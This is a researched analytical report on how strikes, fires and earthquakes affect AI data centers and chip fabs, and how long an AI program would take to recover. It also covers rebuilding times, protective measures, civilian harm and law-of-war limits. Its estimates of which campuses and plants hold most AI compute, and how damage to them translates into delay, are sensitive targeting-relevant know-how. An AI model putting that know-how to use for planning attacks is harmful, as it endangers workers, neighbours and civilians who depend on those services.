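The model's recovery time of 5.3 months for a program that loses half its chips counts all the owner's chips, wherever they are. Amazon could therefore recover its computing power even though its Gulf data centers have gone half a year without restoration. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, which is about $600 million a day. If the Gulf losses came to $5 billion, a figure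 chosen only for illustration, Amazon would spend that much in just over eight days. It can replace the computing power long before it reopens in Bahrain, and it has little reason to install expensive machines there while the attacks continue.

The danger also affected data centers not yet built. Tech Newsday reports that another operator, Pure Data Centre Group, paused its planned investments in the Middle East. Such a pause could matter more than the damaged machines to a program that relied on building in one region.

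### The fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon

On March 10, 2021, a fire in Strasbourg destroyed one of four data centers on a campus run by the French cloud company OVHcloud and burned part of another. The two undamaged buildings lost power. Netcraft, a firm that monitors the internet, counted 3.6 million websites offline. OVHcloud brought the undamaged buildings back over the following weeks. It gave up on the partly burned one after smoke appeared there again, and moved surviving servers to other sites.

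Some customers had no backups, and others had kept them on the same campus. The developer of the online game Rust lost the player data on its European servers. In 2023, a French court ordered OVHcloud to compensate a customer whose backups had burned along with the originals.

On September 26, 2025, sparks from a lithium-ion battery started a fire in a server room at the Daejeon headquarters of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for the South Korean government. Workers were replacing batteries in the room at the time. The Korea Times (2025) reports that firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put the fire out completely. The government first counted 647 systems that had stopped, including 436 that served the public, and later raised the total to 709.

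The fire directly damaged only 96 of these systems. Staff had shut down the other 551 in the first count as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* found, from data given to a member of parliament, that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server at another site that could take over, and that none of the 96 damaged systems did.

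The government had restored 27 percent of the systems by October 9 and half by 21 days after the fire. By October 31, it had restored 89 percent, including all those it ranked most important, and by mid-November 98 percent. The last three came back on December 30, 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*. Staff had moved those three to a cloud service at another government center, in Daegu.

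The worst data loss was on the G-Drive, an online storage system for officials' working files. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that it held 858 terabytes and quotes a ministry source who said it was too large to back up. The other 95 damaged systems had backups.

### Service, data and hardware

Reports of these events often run together the loss of service, data and computing hardware, but the amounts lost were very different.

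| Event | Service | Data | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf strikes, 2026 | Disruption in both regions from March; Bahrain offline since April | Everything stored only in Bahrain or in one UAE zone | 19 racks offline in an early count; no public total |
| Strasbourg fire, 2021 | 3.6 million websites offline; undamaged buildings back within weeks | Whatever customers had not copied to another site | One building and part of a second |
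| Daejeon fire, 2025 | 709 systems stopped; half back in 21 days, all in 95 | 858 terabytes of officials' files | Equipment behind 96 systems |

The recovery time formula counts only lost hardware. In Daejeon, every system on the original list stopped, but the fire damaged the equipment of only about 15 percent of them. An estimate of lost computing power based on the outage would have been several times too high. An attacker could make the same mistake about a frontier program if a power failure took its chatbot offline across a whole country but left the chips intact. Owners can also move chips out of a damaged building, as OVHcloud did with its surviving servers.

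Quick restoration of service after a strike can also lead observers to underestimate the damage, because the program may still have lost much of its stock of machines. When Amazon's customers moved to other regions, their services returned while the machines in the Gulf remained out of use. Those customers were using capacity that would otherwise have been available to someone else.

A frontier developer should find it easier to protect its data than the South Korean government did. The G-Drive held several hundred times as much data as the weights of a top open model take up. Training data and records of experiments need more space, but a company that spends billions on chips can afford to store copies in several places. Permanent data loss, the most lasting harm in the Gulf and Daejeon, would probably add little to the delay unless the developer had been careless.

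### Why a training run is harder to move

A cloud service can move to another data center because its work consists of many small, separate requests. If a bank keeps up-to-date customer records and working software at two sites, either site can process a balance check. Switching to the second site when the first fails is called failover, and it also requires enough spare machines there.

The need for spare machines explains much of what went wrong in the UAE. A service that runs in three equal zones can survive the loss of one only if it normally uses at most two-thirds of its capacity. To survive the loss of two, it can use at most a third, so its owner must pay for three times as much equipment as the service needs, and few customers do. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of standard redundancy to damage at several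 sites at once.

A large training run is much harder to divide. Thousands of chips each process part of the data or hold part of the model, and they must combine their results before the next step can begin. A step may take only seconds. If some of the chips go offline, the whole run stops until engineers restart it from the last saved copy.

Restarting a training run works well after small failures. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, with 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. But Meta was restarting the run on the same cluster. After losing a whole site, a developer would need a similar number of chips on a similarly fast network. It would have to take them from other work, because companies rarely leave so many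 AI chips idle.

Distance makes it difficult to join several smaller groups instead. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, one full exchange of updates is two terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second link. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites have to wait for an exchange after every step, the run proceeds at less than 40 percent of its normal speed. If they exchange updates only once every 100 steps, the wait adds less than 2 percent to the training time.

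Researchers have found ways to exchange updates this rarely. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each group of chips train its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before combining the changes. With eight groups, they matched the quality of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Their *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) spread out the exchanges so that the groups could keep training during them, and greatly reduced the network capacity required. These experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and losses of quality too small to matter at that size could matter in a very large run.

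Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is easier to spread across sites. Separate copies of the model can make the attempts in different places and send back only the results. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using volunteers' computers around the world to generate the attempts. As developers use more of their computing power for this kind of training, they have less need to keep all their chips in one place.

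Large companies have begun to connect their own sites too. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that a dedicated network would join its new AI data center near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, so that both could work on the same training job. In *Could Decentralized Training Solve AI's Power Problem?* (2025), Epoch AI argued that a run using ten gigawatts of power, far more than any at the time, could be spread over about two dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The aim was to find enough electricity, but the same arrangement would also help a program survive an attack.

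If a program trains at only one site and loses it, the run stops completely. A program that splits training equally across ten sites can lose one and continue at about nine-tenths of its former speed, if its software tolerates the loss. Losing a tenth of its chips still delays the program, but multi-site training prevents the much larger interruption that a single strike could otherwise cause.

### Burial, air defense and dispersal

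AWS protects its data centers with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which Chan notes are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. After the strikes, the UAE began considering underground data centers, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware.

Money may not be the main obstacle to building AI data centers underground. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a one-gigawatt AI data center cost $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia for chips and related equipment. If building underground doubled the cost of everything else, the total would rise by roughly 30 to 40 percent, which a state that considered the program vital could probably pay. This is a rough illustration, since no one has built an underground AI data center of that size.

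Cooling is a harder problem. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt data center has to remove about a gigawatt of heat continuously. Evaporation alone would take about 400 liters of water a second. Underground data centers exist where the surroundings help with cooling, such as the Lefdal mine in Norway, which uses cold water from a fjord, but they are much smaller. Burial also does little to conceal a data center, because the heat still has to leave the site.

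Construction time could be a bigger drawback than either. If digging delays new halls by a year and the program keeps its chips in storage until then, it would remain 12 months behind, just as it would after a 12-month production stop. A program that loses every data center in a single attack is only 6.6 months behind a year later. A program that wants to build underground would therefore do better to run its chips in ordinary buildings while it digs, or to bury only a small reserve. Repeated attacks, like those on Bahrain, would strengthen the case for burial, because each would destroy some of the replacements.

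Air defense is quicker to add if the equipment is available. A Patriot battery, the American system that many states use against aircraft and missiles, costs about $1 billion with its interceptors, or around 2 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. But armies and cities also need these batteries, manufacturers take years to deliver new ones, and each protects a limited area. One interceptor costs about $4 million, while an Iranian attack drone is commonly estimated to cost tens of thousands of dollars, so defenders also need cheaper weapons. The UAE had Patriots and other advanced defenses before the war, but drones still reached two AWS sites, though the batteries may have been guarding other places.

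Spreading chips over more sites reduces the damage from each successful strike. If a program has ten equal sites, ten strikes could destroy all its chips, and recovery would take nine months in the model. If the same chips are spread equally over 100 sites, ten strikes would destroy a tenth of them, and recovery would take about five weeks. Dispersal helps even if the attacker knows where the sites are, because it would still have to reach each one.

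Dispersal requires more network links, more staff, and separate power and cooling at every site, and it may make training less efficient. But developers already have trouble finding enough electricity in one place, so some will spread out for commercial reasons. Dispersal is therefore the most likely of the three protections to appear without any decision to prepare for war.

### Harm to civilians

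Most people who lost services in the Gulf were not involved in the war. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact center stopped working, and Emirates NBD, another large bank, had trouble with phone banking, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. The outages also disrupted payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank told customers to visit a branch for urgent transactions, but IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* notes that this did little for the thousands of manual workers who use their phones to receive wages and send money home.

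The Daejeon fire affected public services more widely. Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025) reports that it disrupted postal services, the mobile identity system used for internet banking, and systems at the customs, police and fire agencies. Within three days, the government had restored 46 services, including its main public portal and Korea Post's financial system. Such failures can endanger people if they delay an ambulance or a fire engine, even when nobody dies at the data center.

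The harm depends heavily on how well customers have prepared. Careem recovered overnight, while other customers in the same region lost data permanently. Attacking a data center that only trains AI models would expose fewer people to this kind of harm, but AI chips often share a building with ordinary computers. An attacker may not know which hospitals or emergency services depend on a site. Even the owner may not know, because a cloud company sells to software firms that have customers of their own.

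### Military objectives and proportionality

The law of war limits which objects an attacker may target and how much harm to civilians it may cause. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the standard version of both rules. The United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and Israel has not joined, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers both rules binding on all states as customary law. They apply once an armed conflict begins. The United Nations Charter separately governs whether a state may start one to stop an AI program.

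Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the American military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

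That leaves the legal question open. The test concerns the particular data center, so military work by the same company elsewhere isn't enough. Destroying a site in Bahrain would probably meet the test if commanders were using it to plan operations, but not if it held only banking records and the military's data and software were in American data centers.

A frontier training run is harder to classify. A model that an army intends to use for planning or cyberattacks might qualify, because the test covers an object's intended future use as well as its present one. A commercial model with possible military uses is a much weaker case. The United States interprets the test to include some economic activity that sustains a war effort, but many other states and lawyers reject that interpretation. Yudkowsky's main worry, that a civilian company might lose control of superintelligence, fits the test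 badly because it may involve no military action.

The proportionality rule in Article 51 applies even to attacks on lawful targets. It forbids an attack if the expected deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how to count the loss of digital services. Many include deaths that an attacker can foresee from a failed hospital or emergency system, but not the inconvenience of a banking app that stops for a day. Permanent data loss is less settled. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object" under these rules. On that view, destroying a country's tax records would count for little unless it led to physical harm.

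The expected delay is the advantage to weigh against the civilian harm from a strike. If a program can move to rented chips within weeks, striking its data center brings little advantage. Failover may also reduce the civilian harm, but banks and hospitals would then be competing with the program for the same surviving machines, and a government determined to continue the program could put it first.

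## Chip plants stopped by earthquakes, fires and power cuts

No one is known to have bombed a leading-edge fab, meaning one that makes the most advanced chips. Ukraine has repeatedly attacked Russian chip plants, but the best documented of those plants made chips that would have been advanced in the mid-1990s. The best evidence on how long a modern plant stays idle therefore comes from accidents and natural disasters. None of these events destroyed a whole plant, so estimates of replacement time have to rely on how long companies take to build new ones.

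### Earthquakes in Taiwan

The earthquake of September 21, 1999, which Semiconductor Digest put at magnitude 7.5, shook a science park in Hsinchu that held 28 fabs, six of them TSMC's. TSMC (1999) reported the same morning that its buildings and main plant systems had withstood the shock. Power took several days to return. TSMC's output was 20 percent of normal on the fifth day and 90 percent on the eighth. If it rose steadily in between, the company lost about six days of production, not counting any wafers the earthquake spoiled. Its neighbor UMC announced in *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999) that most of its machines were working again within a week.

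On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake hit Taiwan, its strongest in 25 years. This time TSMC kept its power. Chen and Lin reported in the trade newspaper Digitimes that more than 70 percent of the company's equipment was working again within ten hours, and more than 80 percent in its newest fabs. All its fabs were back to normal within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). Memory makers in Taiwan needed about five days, though PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake* noted that one Micron plant reportedly scrapped over 60 percent of the wafers it was working on.

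A weaker earthquake on January 21, 2025, cost TSMC more, probably because it struck closer to the company's southern plants. TSMC (2025) found no structural damage but had to scrap some wafers. A press estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* puts the number affected at up to 20,000. The loss of $161 million equals little more than half a day's sales for the company, which expected at least $25 billion in revenue that quarter, according to Reuters' *TSMC sees Q1 revenue near lower end of guidance* (2025).

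Spoiled wafers can delay a fab's shipments more than broken machines. A fab holds about three months of unfinished work. If the fab had to scrap all of that work, it would ship almost nothing for three months, even if every machine restarted the next day.

### Fires, a power cut and an explosion

On September 4, 2013, a fire stopped SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China. The plant made DRAM, the working memory of computers and the type of chip that manufacturers stack to make HBM. *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage* (Kuo, 2013) describes a month-long halt that cut the world's DRAM supply by 10 percent in one month, but Chai, of Digitimes Research, reports that SK Hynix restarted part of the plant after three days.

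The later recovery is better documented. Silicon Semiconductor's *SK Hynix's Wuxi fab to recover by mid January 2014* gives the plant's capacity as 30,000 wafers in October and 70,000 in November, with 100,000 planned for December and the usual 130,000 from January. If the plant made nothing for the rest of September, it lost about 300,000 wafers, or 2.3 months of normal output, over a four-and-a-half-month recovery. In the delay formulas, a gradual recovery like this counts as a complete stop of a little over two months.

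In February 2021, a winter storm overloaded the Texas power grid, and Austin's electricity company told large industrial customers to shut down. Samsung later told investors that the stoppage at its Austin fab had affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300–400 billion won. The power was off for only days, but the plant did not return to normal until the end of March.

A month after the storm, a fire broke out at the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the world's car chips. The fire burned about 600 square meters, roughly 5 percent of one clean-room floor. Renesas restarted production on April 17 and regained its earlier capacity on June 24.

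The most recent case is Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, Israel, where part of a gas cylinder exploded in mid-October 2026 while workers were unloading it from a truck. Intel closed the plant for about two weeks. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) describes the damage as the worst documented at any Intel factory and reports that Intel had feared a missile strike on the plant during the war. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* reports that Intel expects to ship fewer server processors into the first quarter of 2027, partly because it must check which unfinished wafers are still usable.

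| Event | Cause | Output lost | Financial loss | Time to full production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, September 1999 | Earthquake and power cut | About six days at TSMC | No comparable figure | 90 percent by day 8 at TSMC |
| Wuxi, September 2013 | Fire | Up to 2.3 months | Quarterly operating profit down about $360 million, mostly because of the fire | 4.5 months |
| Austin, February 2021 | Power cut | About 71,000 wafers | About $270–360 million | About six weeks |
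| Naka, March 2021 | Fire | Four weeks in full, then a partial loss | Up to 24 billion yen in sales (about $220 million) | 14 weeks |
| Taiwan, April 2024 | Earthquake | Some unfinished wafers | $92 million at TSMC | Three days at TSMC |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | Earthquake | Up to 20,000 wafers at TSMC | $161 million at TSMC | Less than three weeks |
| Kiryat Gat, October 2026 | Gas cylinder explosion | At least two weeks | About $600 million in sales | Restart planned after about two weeks; lower shipments into 2027 |

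The TSMC losses are net of insurance. The Wuxi figure is the fall in SK Hynix's operating profit from the previous quarter, calculated from *SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire* (2014). It understates the harm to customers, because memory prices rose nearly 20 percent after the fire and the company sold its remaining chips for more. SK Hynix still made a record profit that year.

### Why most plants restarted quickly

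In every case the buildings survived and most of the machines were still usable. The owners had to clean, realign and test the equipment and replace a small part of it. Taiwanese companies had also learned from earlier earthquakes, which probably helps explain why TSMC's newer fabs recovered faster than its older ones in 2024.

Outside help shortened the repairs further. SK Hynix sent hundreds of experts to Wuxi and replaced some burned machines with equipment from another of its fabs, then installed new ones as they arrived. At Naka, up to 1,600 people a day worked on the repairs, many of them sent by equipment suppliers and carmakers. Each of these companies was the only one in urgent need at the time. After an attack on several plants, the owners would compete for the same specialists and spare machines, and suppliers might refuse to send staff into a war zone.

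Customers of the stopped plants got some of their chips from elsewhere. SK Hynix drew on finished stock and its South Korean plants, according to *SK Hynix partially resumes production at fire-hit plant* (De Maesschalck, 2013). Renesas moved some orders to its other plants and to outside manufacturers. AI companies could move orders to another TSMC fab if it ran the same manufacturing process, but moving to a different manufacturer usually means redesigning the chip, which can take a year or more.

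AI companies could also outbid most other buyers. Suppose AI chips use a third of the wafers made with a certain process, and an attack stops half of that production. The remaining half is still one and a half times what the AI companies were using, so they could keep their supply for a while if phone and computer makers gave up theirs, either because they were outbid or because a government ordered it.

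Early forecasts of the Wuxi recovery were somewhat too pessimistic. The day after the fire, Evertiq's *Fire accident in SK Hynix may lead to potential shortage* (2013) quoted a forecast that rebuilding the clean room would take at least half a year, based on fires at two Taiwanese companies in the 1990s. DRAMeXchange heard estimates of three to six months. An attacker would have less information than these analysts and could easily misjudge the delay from a strike by several months.

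### Bombed chip plants in Russia

Ukraine's attacks on the Kremniy El plant in Bryansk are the closest thing to a direct test of striking a chip plant. Tsybulska, the head of a Ukrainian campaign group, writes in the opinion article *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory* that the plant was Russia's second-largest producer of microelectronics for the Defense Ministry. Tsybulska counts at least seven attacks between 2022 and March 2026.

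The plant recovered from the earlier attacks. UNN's *One of the largest military microelectronics plants in Russia suspends operations* (2024) reported that it stopped work after an attack in October 2024. The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025) reported that another attack stopped it again on January 24, 2025. The plant must therefore have resumed at least some production within about three months, a recovery comparable to those at Wuxi and Naka.

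The attack of March 10, 2026, did much more damage. Ukraine's General Staff said the plant had stopped operating and might stay closed for six months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026). Tsybulska cites analysts who expect the stoppage to last years. About a month later, Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike* relayed a claim by pro-Ukrainian partisans that production had not restarted and that the owners were rushing to restore it. All these sources are Ukrainian or sympathetic to Ukraine, and none establishes how long the plant stayed closed.

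Even a confirmed figure would not apply directly to a fab in Taiwan. Kremniy El's products were far simpler than TSMC's, which should make production easier to restore. But sanctions prevent Russia from ordering Western replacements for its machines, and the makers of some of its Soviet equipment no longer exist, whereas TSMC could buy from every major supplier. The Russian case doesn't show which of these differences has the larger effect.

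### Rebuilding a destroyed fab

Construction times better indicate how long it would take to replace a leading-edge fab. *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. Recent leading-edge plants have taken longer. TSMC broke ground for Fab 18 in Tainan in January 2018 and began volume production there about 27 months later. Its first fab in Arizona took about 42 months, from April 2021 to the last quarter of 2024.

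The owner also needs new machines. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine takes about 18 months to build, but suppliers always have some in progress and could send those to the owner first. The wait would then depend on how many machines were lost. ASML sold 44 extreme ultraviolet machines in 2024. At that rate, replacing 20 would take its entire output for about five and a half months, and replacing 100 would take more than two years. Other chipmakers would have to delay their own expansion, which they might resist.

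Even in a fully equipped fab, the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work, is often low at first and rises as engineers find the causes of defects. At a yield of 40 percent, a fab makes half as many working chips per wafer as it would at 80 percent. A company that copies a process it already runs elsewhere can raise its yield faster. TSMC copied a process from Taiwan to its Arizona fab, and it still took at least six months to get from the first test wafers in April 2024 to volume production.

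A low estimate of the production stop is 12 months, made up of three months to deliver replacement machines, four to install and test them, three to process the first wafers, and two to account for the output lost while production climbs back to normal. This assumes that the owner has an empty, finished clean room at another site and that suppliers divert machines from other customers. SK Hynix's transfer of machines to Wuxi shows that a company can reuse equipment quickly, but nobody has equipped a whole leading-edge fab this way, and the experience in Arizona suggests that four months for installation and testing is optimistic.

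For a high estimate, suppose the owner has no spare clean room, needs six months to clear the site and prepare, and then builds at the pace of the Arizona plant. Production would stop for 48 months. At the pace of Fab 18, it would stop for 33 months. Part of the delay in Arizona came from building in a country where TSMC had little experience. A single plant in Taiwan would therefore probably take less than four years to replace, but replacing several could take longer because of the shortage of machines.

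So destroying a plant would plausibly stop production for one to four years, compared with days to a few months for the accidents. In the simple model, the program's lasting delay is as long as the stoppage, so an attack that causes no more damage than the Wuxi fire would delay a program by only about two months. The estimate therefore depends more on how badly a strike is assumed to damage a plant than on anything else.

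### Fabs, memory plants and packaging lines

A long stoppage at fabs, HBM plants or packaging lines would delay AI chip production, but other suppliers could make up the lost output more easily for some of these facilities than for others.

| | Fabs for AI processors | HBM plants | Advanced packaging lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main firms outside China | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | TSMC, ASE, Amkor and Intel |
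| Ease of replacement | Low: a new manufacturer usually requires a redesign | Moderate: owners can convert ordinary DRAM lines, but chip companies must test the memory | Higher: owners can convert existing buildings, though some packages need a redesign |
| Time to build a new plant | About 2¼ to 3½ years | About 2 to 3 years | About 1 to 2¼ years |

The HBM figure is partly a judgment. SK Hynix began building a new memory fab in Cheongju, South Korea, in April 2024 and opened its clean room about 18 months later, but still had to install and test most of the equipment. Converting an existing DRAM plant would be faster, because HBM starts as DRAM, but the owner would have to add stacking equipment and pass customers' tests. That last step can be slow. Samsung, one of the world's most experienced memory makers, announced a 12-layer HBM product in February 2024 but, according to the South Korean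 press, did not pass Nvidia's tests for it until September 2025.

Packaging capacity has grown much faster. TSMC told investors that in 2024 it would more than double its capacity for the type of packaging used in most AI chips, and that it would double it again in 2025. In August 2024, it bought an existing factory from the display maker Innolux and planned to start packaging chips there about a year later. A new building takes longer. Amkor broke ground for a packaging plant in Arizona in October 2025 and expects to start production in early 2028.

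Intel could become a larger alternative to TSMC for chip packaging. Chen (2026) reports in *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins*, citing supply-chain sources, that Intel is pushing ahead with several packaging technologies after investments from the US government, SoftBank and Nvidia. Its main method joins chips through small silicon bridges, while TSMC's most common one places them on a larger shared layer. A chip designed for one method can't simply move to the other, so Intel would be most useful to customers who had prepared for both.

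A packaging stoppage is also easier to make up afterwards than a fab stoppage, because it leaves a backlog of processors to work through. Fabs can keep making processors and store them while the packaging lines are down. If packaging stops for 12 months and the replacement lines can handle 50 percent more processors than the fabs deliver, they clear the backlog in another 24 months, and most of the lasting lag disappears. This requires the memory plants to build up a reserve of HBM while packaging is down.

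### Why fabs are hard to bury or split up

The first three sections of Fab 18 were designed to have a total of more than 160,000 square meters of clean room. A fab also needs large amounts of very pure water, many specialized gases and a steady power supply, and its owner keeps replacing machines as the technology changes. All this would be harder underground, and nobody is known to have built a leading-edge fab there.

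Some evidence suggests that chip plants could be built underground. SNOLAB, a physics laboratory in Canada, keeps about 5,000 square meters at clean-room standards two kilometers below the surface, so depth alone does not rule out clean rooms. However, its air is not as clean as in the most sensitive areas of a fab, and its floor space is about a thirtieth of Fab 18's. Heat is less of a problem than it is for AI data centers. TSMC used about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of less than three gigawatts across all its plants, whereas a single large AI data center may use a gigawatt.

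The cost may be bearable too. Machines make up roughly three-quarters of the price of a leading-edge fab, so if building underground doubled the cost of everything else, the total would rise by about 25 percent, or $5–10 billion. Delay would be a bigger problem than expense. A government that wanted to move existing production underground would have to wait years for the new halls, then either stop machines to move them or compete for new ones. Burying only new plants would make more sense, but would leave most production above ground for a long time.

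Splitting a fab into many small ones would require more machines. Each wafer goes through more than 1,000 steps on many kinds of machine, and every site needs at least one of each. If a machine can process 10,000 wafers a month and a small fab makes only 2,000, the machine sits idle four-fifths of the time, and five such fabs would need five machines to do the work of one. Engineers would also have to find and fix defects at every site. Wartime governments have dispersed simpler factories, but a chipmaker can't easily send each stage of the work to a different workshop, because wafers return to the same types of machine many times.

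Japanese researchers have tried to get around this with the Minimal Fab, a set of small machines that process wafers about half an inch wide and need no large clean room. It can make simple chips in small numbers without a giant plant, but its circuits are far too coarse for AI chips.

Building more full-sized plants in different places is more promising. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2025 that around 30 percent of the company's capacity for its most advanced processes would be in Arizona once its planned fabs there were complete. Commercial and political pressure is already dispersing production, but only as fast as fabs can be built. The benefit could be large. If ten equal plants made a program's chips and one stopped for 24 months, the lasting lag in the model would be just over one month, provided the others kept growing.

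Air defense is more attractive for chip plants because there are so few of them that a few Patriot batteries could cover a much larger share of the world's chip production than of its data centers. A battery costs 2.5 to 5 percent as much as a leading-edge fab, which is no cheaper in relative terms than protecting a one-gigawatt data center. Owners can also prepare to recover from damage instead of trying to prevent all of it. An empty clean room at a second site costs far less than a complete fab, and having one is the main difference between the low and high estimates of the production stop.

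### Danger to workers and neighbors

Chip plants use toxic, corrosive and flammable materials, and a serious accident can kill people. The explosion in Kiryat Gat killed two workers and injured a third. Tom's Hardware's *Two killed, one seriously hurt in explosion at Intel’s chip plant* reports that the fire involved a toxic gas used to clean chipmaking equipment. A release of such materials could also endanger people outside the plant, especially in the industrial parks where many fabs stand close to other factories and homes.

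The attacks in Russia killed more people. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Six killed and 42 injured in Ukrainian missile strike on Russian city* (2026) reports the regional governor's first count for the March attack on Kremniy El. Tsybulska later put the death toll at seven. In June 2026, an attack on a semiconductor plant in Voronezh killed at least five people, wounded dozens and damaged several residential buildings, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Voronezh's governor said most of the plant's employees had reached a shelter in time. These casualty figures come from Russian officials and do not distinguish harm caused by chemicals inside the plants from harm caused by the weapons.

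A strike on a large fab could kill many more people than one on a data center, because fabs employ far more staff and run day and night. Kremniy El had over 1,700 employees, while a large data center may need a few hundred or fewer once it is running. Chip plant workers remain civilians under the law of war even if the plant is a lawful target, so an attacker must count their expected deaths in the proportionality test. Those deaths would also lengthen the stoppage. Tsybulska points out that experienced process engineers are scarce even in peacetime and could take years to replace. A warning that gave staff time to leave would save lives but also preserve the knowledge the owner needs to rebuild.

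## The American program: data centers at home, chips from Taiwan and South Korea

The United States has most of the world's AI chips but makes very few of them. American companies design the chips, buy the processors from Taiwan and most of the memory from South Korea, and install the finished machines mainly at home. An attacker would therefore have to strike mainly the United States to destroy the chips already installed, but mainly other countries to cut off the supply of new ones.

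### Computing power on American soil

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An earlier Epoch AI comparison, which covered only large clusters, put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 percent in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because little information about China's machines is public.

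Published totals of the world's AI chips go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, and Epoch AI estimated about 20 million for the end of 2025. If the total has since grown at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI measured in November 2026, it reached about 48 million by early December, with about 35 million in the United States. Epoch AI's range for the share of chips running in data centers at the end of 2025 centers on about 70 percent. If that share still holds, about 24 million H100 equivalents are running in the United States, though this estimate could easily be off by a quarter in either direction.

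Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend roughly $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 percent of the country's GDP.

AI developers often rent computing power from the companies that own the data centers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google also has its own frontier laboratory, so damage to its data centers could slow both its own AI program and Anthropic's competing one, along with Google's search and advertising businesses.

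Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, but most of them hold ordinary computers. Epoch AI tracks 99 of the world's largest AI sites, which together can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computers. Most of these sites are in the United States, including the five largest, which belong to five different companies. Those five hold the equivalent of 4.85 million H100s, about a fifth of the estimated working American stock.

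There seems to be no published count of how many campuses hold half of the American total, but these figures give a rough minimum. Half of the working stock is 12 million H100 equivalents, and about 7 million of that must be at campuses outside the top five. Each of those campuses can hold at most 0.77 million, the size of the fifth-largest, so reaching half would take at least ten more campuses, or 15 in all.

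The upper end is less certain. If the other 94 sites had as much computing power per megawatt as the top five, they would hold about 12.4 million H100 equivalents, and at most 60 campuses would account for half the American stock. But they probably have older chips. If they had half as much computing power per megawatt, all 99 sites together would fall just short of half the stock. The number of campuses needed is therefore probably between 15 and a little over 100. Even 15 is several times the two or three plants that Scher and colleagues estimate supported the technology in most AI chips.

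AI computing power may be becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while new chip deliveries have doubled every nine months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large American sites held about 15 percent of all the AI computing power delivered worldwide. By the estimates above, the five largest alone now hold about 10 percent.

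A single program can depend on far fewer sites than the country does. If OpenAI still uses 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips, it has the equivalent of 3.4 to 5 million H100s. The largest campus built for it holds the equivalent of about 1 million, or 20 to 30 percent of OpenAI's total. Losing that campus would interrupt much of the company's work but remove only about 4 percent of the country's stock of AI chips.

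### American chips abroad

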